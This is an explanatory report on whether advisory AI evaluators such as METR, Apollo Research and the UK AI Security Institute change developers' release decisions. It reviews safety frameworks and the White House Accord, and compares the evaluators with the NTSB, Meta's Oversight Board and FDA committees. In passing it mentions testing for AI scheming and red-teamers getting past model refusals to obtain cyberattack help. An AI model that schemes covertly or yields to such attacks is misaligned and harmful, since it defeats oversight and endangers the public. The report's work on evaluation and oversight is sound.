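# Whether AI evaluators without veto power change developers' release decisions

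## Who the evaluators are and who decides on a release

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let outside organisations test a model before launch. The testers check whether the model could secretly work against its users, break into computer networks, or help a novice make a biological weapon. They report what they find to the developer and sometimes to the public. An advisory evaluator is an outside body that does this testing with no legal or contractual power to block the release. The main evaluators of advanced AI do not have a veto, which is the power to stop a release whatever the developer wants.

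Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a team of evaluators gets past a new model's refusals in an afternoon and has it plan a cyberattack. The team sends the developer its transcripts. The developer can then patch the weakness, postpone the launch, release the model only to selected customers, launch and monitor for abuse, or launch and do nothing. Each of these is a release decision, a term that covers whether a model comes out, when, to whom and with what protections. Company executives make the decision. The evaluators can argue with them and can sometimes publish their findings, depending on the contract they signed to get access.

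### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that studies AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its past work measured what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has studied whether agents might act in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. Donations pay for nearly all of its work. METR names foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In one pilot,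 described in METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally.

Apollo Research began in 2023 and concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before public deployment in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Its finances differ from METR's. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still supports its governance and some of its research. Apollo is also building tools to monitor AI agents and is looking for its first customers among the leading companies that develop or use them.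 Some of those customers could be developers whose models it tests, which gives Apollo a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo has reserved one of its three current board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. This may help, but the other two directors can outvote that one.

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which set it up in November 2023 and has backed it with £360 million. It has roughly 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. The staff test whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether models can manipulate people, and how well the models' protections hold. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. The institute's red team, which attacks models to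 find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT at the time. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix such problems and report back. However, the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the companies train their models.

The AI Security Institute did not ask for the power to block releases either. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, its staff judged the science too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. On this view, nobody could yet write the pass-or-fail standard that a veto needs.

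The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department and tests models mainly for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It receives about $10 million in federal funding this year, according to The Star. The British £360 million is a total rather than a yearly budget, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The US government relies on developers' cooperation to test models. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that, under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for thirty days before its public release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the scheme as a continuation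 of the voluntary 2023 commitments, in which developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release. The Commerce Department has coercive tools, including export controls, but the testers do not control them.

Evaluators need the developer's consent even to access a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) stress in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give the evaluator authority over its design or the resources it needs. In their scheme, an evaluator controls its resources only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. Philanthropic grants meet this condition, but company credits meet it only partly. By this measure, METR controls its donations but not its free model access, which a displeased developer could withdraw.

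### From training to launch

Most large developers make release decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will look for severe risks, what protections it will use at each level of danger, and who signs off. METR prototyped the underlying idea of tying protections to measured capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents. A developer in California now faces a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that nobody has settled what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) has added a separate document explaining how its practices line up with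 the new laws.

Outsiders seldom see the first stage, training. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier. It wants embedded assessments, in which outsiders work within the company with roughly an employee's access. Developers may also give a new model to their own staff well before the public gets it. That is also a release decision, and outside evaluators' views can easily come too late to affect it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

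Next, the developer's own staff test the model and compare the results with the thresholds in the framework. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Safeguards here are any measures that make a model harder to misuse or easier to supervise, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring how people use it.

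Advisory evaluators usually start at about this point, and how much they can find depends on how long they have. Some get no access before launch, others get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. The UK institute has described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If those tests find something worrying, staff attack the model by hand for another week or two. In the deepest tier, outside specialists join the testing, which sometimes includes trials of how much the model helps real people and can take several weeks. If a worrying result appears two weeks before launch, there is time for the second tier but not the third, unless the developer delays the launch.

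A finding is easiest to act on while engineers are still working on safeguards. They can add a filter or retrain the model's refusals without reopening the decision to launch. Much of the communication between the UK institute and the companies is about findings of this kind. The engineers and their managers can also decide that an attack is too contrived to worry about, and an evaluator who disagrees has to appeal to someone more senior.

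Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protection. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Outside evaluators may therefore need to convince another group of advisers before their findings reach anyone with the authority to act on them.

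Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses part of the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway.

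Outside reviewers enter Anthropic's process late. They review its risk report, a written argument about whether the risks from the company's models are acceptable, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each launch. Anthropic must commission a full outside review if the report covers a model capable enough to cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. It must also commission one if the trust asks. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board, when the two executives have normally already approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this. Reviewers can recommend ways to reduce risk and can publish their disagreements, apart from confidential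 details, but Anthropic has not committed to responding.

The effect of a finding also depends on what the developer's framework says. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached a new danger level before adequate protections were ready. An evaluator who showed that a model had reached that level could have pointed to that commitment. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits the company to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. In other situations, Anthropic would use the same evidence to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

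At many other companies, an outsider could not tell from the published framework whom to persuade. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and the median score was 18%. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study measured only written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

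When developers launch a model, they publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The public often first learns from this document that outsiders tested the model. The developer writes the card, so it has a large say in how prominently an awkward result appears. Evaluators who can publish independently may release their own findings around the same time or soon after. The UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model.

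### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models, the most advanced ones, should have four layers of control:

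1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the wording given by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
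4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluator, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

In the third layer, the outside evaluator assesses only the controls, and could truthfully report that they all work as designed without addressing whether the model is too dangerous to launch. The second and fourth layers, both inside the company, are responsible for fixing problems. The wording on outside assessment sets no deadline, so a company could launch first and have its controls assessed afterwards.

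Under the accord, an evaluator's warning should also reach board members responsible for following it up, even if the chief executive would prefer to drop it. The accord names no penalty for a company that ignores the warning and gives the evaluator no power to stop a release, so the value of this provision depends on how independent the board committee is. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories left open turning it into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amazon, which has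 worked with METR, is not a signatory.

### Why other fields are useful evidence

Advisory evaluation of frontier AI is only a few years old, and much of the communication between evaluators and developers is private. Advisory bodies in other fields have fuller records going back decades, which make it possible to count how often people took their advice. Accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board issue recommendations that neither airlines nor regulators have to accept. Government auditors report on agencies they cannot command, and expert committees vote on new drugs knowing that the regulator may decide otherwise. The comparison with AI is imperfect because accident investigators arrive after the harm, when there is physical evidence and the public wants answers, whereas AI evaluators usually warn about something that has not happened yet. Drug committees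 are closer in timing because they give their view before approval, but they advise a regulator that can refuse the product, while AI evaluators mostly advise the company that wants to release the model.

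## Measuring whether advice is followed

The US National Transportation Safety Board has closed (stopped pursuing) more than 13,000 of its safety recommendations. Recipients have carried out 82% of these, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This percentage omits recommendations that are still open and includes changes that recipients would have made anyway, so it does not support a prediction that AI developers will act on about four warnings in five. Using such figures for AI requires first deciding what counts as a change and how to tell whether the advice caused it.

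### A scale of outcomes

An evaluator's findings can alter a release decision a great deal or not at all. From strongest to weakest, the outcomes are:

1. Release cancelled: the developer abandons the launch for good.
2. Release delayed: everybody waits, usually while engineers fix a problem or evaluators run more tests.
3. Release restricted: some users get the model and others do not. The developer might offer it only to customers it has vetted.
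4. Safeguards added: the model comes out on schedule and to the planned users, but with an extra filter, retrained refusals or closer monitoring.
5. Documents corrected: the developer changes its system card or risk report, so readers get a more accurate account of the same model.
6. No change.

The scale's order is rough. A three-day delay matters less than a good filter that stays in place for as long as people use the model, and limiting access to a few security firms for a year restricts the model more than delaying its release by two weeks. Anyone using the scale should also record how long a delay lasted and whether a new safeguard worked when someone attacked it again. A developer that cancels a public launch may still use the model internally, so internal use should be recorded separately.

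A measure of evaluators' influence should include only findings that call for action, because a developer has no reason to change its plans when evaluators look for a dangerous capability and find none. Such findings are easy to identify in transport, where accident boards write numbered recommendations, each with a named recipient. AI evaluators may hand over only a set of transcripts, and unless someone records what changes the evaluators wanted, nobody can check later whether the developer made them.

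### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual change is one that the developer would not have made, or not as soon, without the advice. Suppose that 100 companies receive the same recommendation and 80 make the change, but 50 of those 80 would have made it anyway. The adoption rate is 80%, and the advice made a difference at 30 companies. In general:

influence = P(change with advice) − P(change without advice)

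An adoption rate at best estimates P(change with advice), the probability that a developer makes a change when advised to. Advice can also matter by making a change happen sooner, especially in AI, where developers release new models every few months. If advice brings a safeguard forward by six months, the safeguard may protect a model that would otherwise not have had it.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the advice, so the evidence has to be indirect. Dated drafts are probably the best kind, because they can show whether the developer had planned a safeguard before the evaluation. If a launch plan written before the evaluation has no filter for a certain attack, and the plan from the week after the evaluators' report has one, the report is the obvious explanation.

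The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can mark a recommendation "Closed—Reconsidered" if the recipient was already complying before the board issued it. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, examined 187 recommendations from 2015 to 2019 and found four with this label. Typically, the recipient had finished the work in the weeks before the board formally issued the recommendation.

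The board may still have influenced those four. Investigators talk to companies and regulators long before they publish, and some recipients act on what they hear. After a streetcar derailed near Boston in October 2024, for example, investigators urged the transit authority to put cameras on its streetcars, and it began installing them across the whole fleet the following April. The NTSB lists this as a "safety action", a change made without a formal recommendation. It counted 356 safety actions in 2025, nearly three times the number of recommendations it issued, and none of them count toward its adoption rate. However, its definition also includes actions that began independently of an investigation, so the board cannot take credit for all 356.

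The draft to look for is one written before the evaluators first spoke to the developer, because a draft from just before they published may already contain changes they prompted. AI evaluators usually share transcripts during testing, so a comparison that starts from the published report would miss whatever engineers fixed in the meantime.

A quick response to a recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation caused it. In 2018 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to ban commercial open-door flights that used harnesses passengers could not quickly release. According to Roggow, the FAA issued the ban three days later. The recommendation may have prompted the ban, or the FAA's lawyers may have nearly finished it already. One would need the FAA's drafts to find out.

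Comparing a document or product before and after advice is given shows what changed, and sometimes the change matches the advice very closely. In 2022 a missing lock ring caused a DHC-3 seaplane to crash in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Following advice from the National Transportation Safety Board, the manufacturer revised its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle that part. Such a specific revision is clearly connected to the crash, but it is harder to tell how much the board's advice contributed, because the crash itself gave the manufacturer every reason to look at the ring. With AI evaluators, the difficulty is more often that the developer's own testers may have found the same weakness around the same time.

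Changes in usage figures are harder to interpret. Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The Board advised Meta to relax its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr"). According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5% after Meta changed the rules. The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Israel's war with Hezbollah was escalating as the later period began, which would probably have increased use of the word under any policy.

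The developer can also say why it made a change. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes on Meta's behalf that the company followed the Board's guidance by making its notices more specific for users whose posts it removes after government reports. Turner also describes the Board as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". A company that pays for an adviser wants the money to look well spent, so such praise is weak evidence. An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence, such as a developer saying that outsiders found an attack its own testers had missed.

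A comparison with firms that received no advice helps to show what would have happened without it. Meta began labelling AI-made content in May 2024 in response to an Oversight Board recommendation. YouTube and TikTok, which the Board does not advise, also introduced labels for such content in 2023 and 2024, so Meta might well have done so anyway, though perhaps later or in another form. But such comparisons can understate an adviser's influence, because rivals read published advice. The NTSB sometimes encourages this, as when it sent recommendations to all the largest US railways after a trainee died on the CSX railway in 2023. If a second AI developer quietly fixes a weakness that evaluators found in the first developer's model, the two companies will look alike even though the evaluators influenced both.

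### Working out an adoption rate

Most advisory bodies do not attempt the counterfactual test. They publish an adoption rate, which is a simple fraction:

adoption rate = recommendations that recipients carried out ÷ recommendations counted

The result depends heavily on which recommendations go into the bottom half. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the board issued 131 recommendations in 2025, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" are closure statuses, the labels that a body gives a recommendation when it stops pursuing it. One can divide the acceptable closures either by all 76 closures with these labels or by the number of new recommendations:

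67 ÷ (67 + 9) = 67 ÷ 76 = 88%

67 ÷ 131 = 51%

Neither percentage is the chance that a recipient will follow a new recommendation. The 88% excludes recommendations that are still open, and those that recipients resist can stay open for years while the board keeps pressing. The US road safety regulator scored 100% on this measure in 2025, with five acceptable closures and no unacceptable ones, but at the end of the year it had 62 open recommendations for which the NTSB judged its response unacceptable.

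The 51% is a ratio between two different sets of recommendations. The NTSB usually takes several years to close a recommendation, so most of the 67 probably date from before 2025, while most of the 131 were too new for anyone to have carried them out. The board also counts each new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts a closure once for each recipient. A recommendation sent to all fifty states would add one to the issued total and might eventually add fifty to the closures. Counted by recipient, the board issued 302 recommendations in 2025, which would lower the 51% to 22%.

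The NTSB's annual report gives different closure figures for the same year, with 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable. The acceptable closures are 90% of all closures, 86% of recommendations issued, or 37% of recommendations issued if each is counted once per recipient. The board describes its counting rule the same way in both places and does not explain the difference. For urgent recommendations, the annual report lists 14 issued and 16 closed as acceptable, which gives an adoption rate of 114%.

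A better method is to track every recommendation from a certain period, which Roggow's 187 aviation recommendations allow. By January 2025 the NTSB had closed 80 of them as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable. Another 69 were still open, and nine no longer applied because the board had reconsidered its advice or the recipient had ceased to exist. After five to ten years, recipients had completed 43% of all 187, compared with 73% of those closed as acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB was satisfied with the recipients' plans for 55 of the open recommendations. If recipients finish all 55, the 43% will rise to 72%.

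This group also gives a better idea of how long adoption takes. The median time to closure was 1,463 days, or four years, but that counts only recommendations the board had closed. About two-thirds of those, roughly 79, had closed within 1,766 days. That is well under half of the group's 187 recommendations, so the median for the whole group must be longer than 1,766 days, or nearly five years. The board closed the group's only two urgent recommendations much faster, both within 130 days.

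AI developers would have replaced a model several times in five years, so an adoption rate for AI evaluators would need a short, fixed deadline. For example, evaluators could report the share of findings that the developer had dealt with by launch day and the share 90 days later. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, uses a fixed interval of four years for its own rate.

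The NTSB's long-run acceptance rate for its safety recommendations has hardly changed in decades. *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, and it never rose above 82.5% in between. Such a smooth series is almost certainly cumulative, with each year's closures added to all the earlier ones, so recent closures barely affect it. If the board had judged all 113 of its acceptable closures in 2025 unacceptable, the long-run rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The rate therefore can't show whether recipients have recently become more or less willing to accept recommendations.

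The 82% also mixes willing recipients with reluctant ones. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues reviewed 25 years of aviation recommendations for *Up in the Air*, an InvestigateTV investigation, and found that 1,396 of 1,752 had gone to the FAA. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of those as unacceptable or replaced them with new recommendations after later crashes. Another 187 were still open (the match with Roggow's total is a coincidence), and the board was dissatisfied with the response to about a third of these. That leaves roughly 62% that the FAA could have carried out so far. The true share may differ slightly, because replacing a recommendation does not always mean that the FAA had refused it, and some of the other closures were for advice that no longer applied.

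### Rates at other advisory bodies

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates major chemical accidents. By August 2026 it had closed 927 of its 1,054 recommendations, or 88%. The CSB also closes recommendations that recipients have refused and ones that no longer apply, so this figure does not measure how many were adopted.

The CSB could have truthfully reported different success rates depending on which recommendations it counted. Its *Recommendations Statistics* for January 2017 lists 788 recommendations, of which 599 were closed. In 523 cases, recipients had done what the CSB asked, an acceptable alternative, or more. That is 66% of all recommendations and 87% of closed ones. The rate rises to 96% if one excludes closed recommendations that no longer applied or that the CSB had reconsidered or replaced, because only 23 of the remaining closures were unacceptable.

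Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) rates each response by how far it deals with the underlying danger. Since 1990, 84% of responses have earned the top rating, "Fully Satisfactory", according to *TSB's annual review* (2026). The board's chair, Yoan Marier, told Canadian MPs that the board had issued 630 recommendations and that recipients had fully dealt with about 84% of them (transcript on openparliament.ca). The Canadian rate therefore seems to include open recommendations in its denominator, which makes it a tougher measure than the NTSB's 82%.

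The overall percentage is just as insensitive to recent events. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) assessed 66 outstanding recommendations and gave nine responses the top rating. A year later it assessed 57 and gave the top rating to one, on helicopter and aeroplane pilots' instrument-flying skills. The overall percentage was 84% both times, even though progress had nearly stopped. In the second review, the board also downgraded the regulator's response on automatic train controls, because the regulator still lacked a detailed plan or clear timetable, and recorded a refusal to require stability checks for all small commercial fishing vessels.

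The Oversight Board is the closest of these bodies to an AI evaluator, since it advises a technology company, Meta, that also pays for it. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, but it only has to respond publicly within 60 days to recommendations about its policies. In 2024 the Board issued 65 decisions and 48 recommendations. Only the recommendations are useful evidence about advice, because a high rate of compliance with the rulings would show only that Meta keeps its agreement to obey them. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, said in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" to treat individual rulings as very meaningful in themselves, and that they help mainly when the Board connects them to wider problems.

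The Board's headline figure is that Meta has implemented, is making progress on, or says it already does 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations. A status table in the same report, dated August 2025, shows that much less of the work was finished. Published information showed full implementation of 60 recommendations (19%) and partial implementation of another 47, for a combined 34%. Meta had reported progress on 89 more. It said it had implemented or already did a further 47, but published nothing to demonstrate this. These four groups total 243 recommendations, or 77%, slightly more than the headline figure, and the Board does not explain the difference.

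Meta's own figure is higher still. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing, or "exploring the feasibility" of implementing, 80% of 326 recommendations. Exploring feasibility does not always lead to implementation, and by August 2025 Meta had declined 12 recommendations after doing so.

| Body | Published rate | What it counts | Completed, as a share of all recommendations | Who judges closure or completion | Median time to closure |
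|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 1967–2025 | 82% | Closed recommendations that recipients carried out | About 68% | Board members, by vote | 1,463 days for closed aviation recommendations from 2015–2019 |
| CSB, to August 2026 | 88% | Recommendations closed for any reason | 66% in January 2017 | Board members, by vote, after staff review | Not known |
| Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 1990–2026 | 84% | Responses rated Fully Satisfactory | About 84% | The board | Not known |
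| Oversight Board, January 2021–August 2025 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 34%, including partial implementation | The Board, from published evidence | Not known |
| Meta on the Oversight Board, to December 2025 | 80% | Commitments to implement or to explore feasibility | Not given | Meta | Not known |

The 68% for the NTSB is an estimate from its totals of more than 13,000 recommendations closed and more than 15,700 issued, which may not use the same units. Even so, the published rates differ by at most 14 points, while the shares of completed work range from 34% to 84%. The Oversight Board's low figure may partly reflect its age, since it is much younger than the other bodies and some of its advice will take Meta years to carry out.

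### Biases in the published rates

Advisers can raise their adoption rate by asking for less. This is hard to detect because the records omit recommendations that advisers were afraid to make. The Oversight Board's critics think its dependence on Meta has had this effect. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's development, told Platformer that the funding arrangement limits members' willingness to push back. In 2025 the press and former employees made serious allegations about Meta's chatbots, its research on child safety and its income from fraudulent advertising. The Board said little or nothing about them, which did not lower its 74% adoption rate. Carozza agreed that the Board had room to speak more generally.

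AI evaluators that rely on developers for model access, or hope to sell to them, have similar reasons for caution. If an evaluator knows that a developer will never postpone a launch, it may ask for a filter instead and count its advice as followed when the developer adds one.

The NTSB can ask for expensive changes more easily than the FAA can. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told InvestigateTV that the regulator has to justify the cost of new rules, while the board can recommend whatever it thinks right. The reporters found references to cost-benefit analysis in the correspondence on at least 29 recommendations where the board considered the FAA's response unacceptable, and the word "cost" in 90. The FAA's adoption rate may therefore be low partly because the board recommends ambitious changes, and an adviser with a 60% adoption rate could be changing more than one with a 90% rate.

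The adviser also usually judges whether its advice was followed. At the NTSB and the CSB, board members vote on whether to close a recommendation and how to label the outcome. They know the subject and have read the correspondence, but a high rate of followed recommendations helps them justify their budgets. They can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a cheaper solution that works. The NTSB reduces this risk by accepting alternatives that meet its objective and by dropping recommendations when the recipient convinces it that they would not work. AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) reports that only two people have been making decisions at the CSB since July 2025, although its board should have five members.

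Letting the recipient judge its own compliance is worse, as a disagreement between Meta and the Oversight Board illustrates. Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, with another tool. The Board recommended that former CrowdTangle users get access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. It said it would consider the recommendation implemented when Meta provided a full list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta refused to provide the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation "complete".

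The Board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta gave no survey result but also marked this recommendation "complete". Both recommendations carried the commitment level "Implementing in Part", which Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page defines as agreeing with the overall aim and doing work "related to the board's guidance". Almost any related work could meet that definition. Because the Board states in advance what evidence would satisfy it, outsiders can at least see where it and Meta disagree. An AI evaluator could likewise name in advance the test that a repaired model should pass.

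A grade that was accurate when assigned can go out of date. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* page links to three surveys in which the CSB checked whether recipients of major closed recommendations were still doing what they had agreed to do. AI safeguards need these checks more often, because a developer can loosen a filter or replace the model soon after evaluators record the problem as fixed.

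Adoption rates count each recommendation once, however large the request. In the seaplane case, the NTSB closed one recommendation after the manufacturer sent operators a message about unapproved seals. Since 2016 the board has also been asking the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter flights and air taxis. That request was still open at the start of 2025, and InvestigateTV counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the board to repeat it. Roggow noticed that advice about management, staffing and regulation was relatively more common among the unacceptable responses, although the study included no statistical test. If recipients do tend to refuse the more demanding requests, the adoption rate will be higher than it would be if recommendations were weighted by importance.

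Suppose an AI evaluator asks for six corrections to a system card, two new filters and a month's delay, and the developer agrees to everything except the delay. The adoption rate is eight out of nine, or 89%, even though the model comes out on the day the developer originally planned. Recording each request at its level on the scale of outcomes would show that the developer accepted every correction and safeguard but didn't change the release date.

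Finally, recipients may already have planned the change. Meta has a formal category for this, "Work Meta Already Does", and the Oversight Board includes such cases in its headline rate. They should not count as evidence of influence, because either Meta was already doing the work and the advice made no difference, or it was not and has not followed the advice. The status table groups these cases with those where Meta said it had acted on the advice but published no proof, so they cannot be removed separately. Excluding the whole group of 47 would leave 62% of the Board's recommendations either implemented at least in part or in progress, and Meta may also have planned some of those before the Board wrote to it.

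## When advisers report before a launch or approval

An adviser who reports before a launch asks somebody to give up money, and often miss an announced date, to prevent harm that may never happen. AI evaluators are in this position, unlike accident investigators, so they are most comparable to people who advise before a company sells a drug, an army orders a weapon in bulk or a rocket launches.

Advisers at this stage often attach conditions instead of giving a plain yes or no. They might ask for a trial to be finished or a faulty part to be repaired, whereas an outright no includes nothing that would change the adviser's mind. Some conditions require a delay ("not yet"), while others let the launch proceed as long as the repair gets done ("yes, if you fix this"). The decision-maker can also accept only part of the advice, by agreeing to the repair but refusing to wait for it.

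### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In a hard case it can call an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside medical and scientific experts, with some members representing patients, the community or industry. With rare exceptions, the committee has to meet in public. Members hear the evidence, sometimes including trial results that would otherwise stay confidential, and usually vote on a question from the FDA, such as whether the evidence supports approval. The vote does not bind the agency's leaders, who make the final decision (Federation of American Scientists, *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*).

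In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 and the agency's subsequent decisions. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 88% of the votes, both overall and on new drugs. However, 147 of the 207 votes on new drugs were favourable, so an agency that ignored its committees and approved everything would still have matched 71% of them, which makes the votes against approval a better test of influence.

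| Committee's vote on a new drug | What the FDA had done one year later | What the FDA had done by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because the committee later voted again on the same drug.

The FDA rarely approved a drug within a year of a negative vote, but by November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that received one. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a favourable one. Companies may have produced new evidence during the longer wait, so many of the late approvals may not have overruled the committee.

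The FDA seldom asked its advisers whether the new evidence resolved their objections. Of the 26 drugs it approved after committee members first voted against them, it took only six back to the committee for a second vote, and all six votes were favourable.

The length of follow-up affects whether the FDA or its advisers look more cautious. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of votes from 2008 to 2015 that followed each drug for only one year. It found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more often stricter. In the newer study, which had years of follow-up, the FDA approved the drug after a negative vote in 20 of the 25 disagreements about new drugs. A study of AI evaluators that stopped at launch day could also miss later changes, such as a developer switching on a feature three months after holding it back at launch.

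Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the advisers may have predicted what the FDA would have done anyway, or that the agency may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants.

The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice, and it has been asking less often, with 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). The burden of preparing for meetings may explain part of the fall. In at least one case, though, the FDA did not consult a committee that it had reason to expect would disagree. Its vaccine committee had declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised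 that dose without calling the committee back. The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees stayed high throughout these years, so a decision-maker can usually follow an adviser's recommendations while consulting it on fewer decisions.

The best-known clash was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more complete data, it then found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly, but the other trial showed no such benefit. In November 2020, ten of the committee's eleven members voted against the drug.

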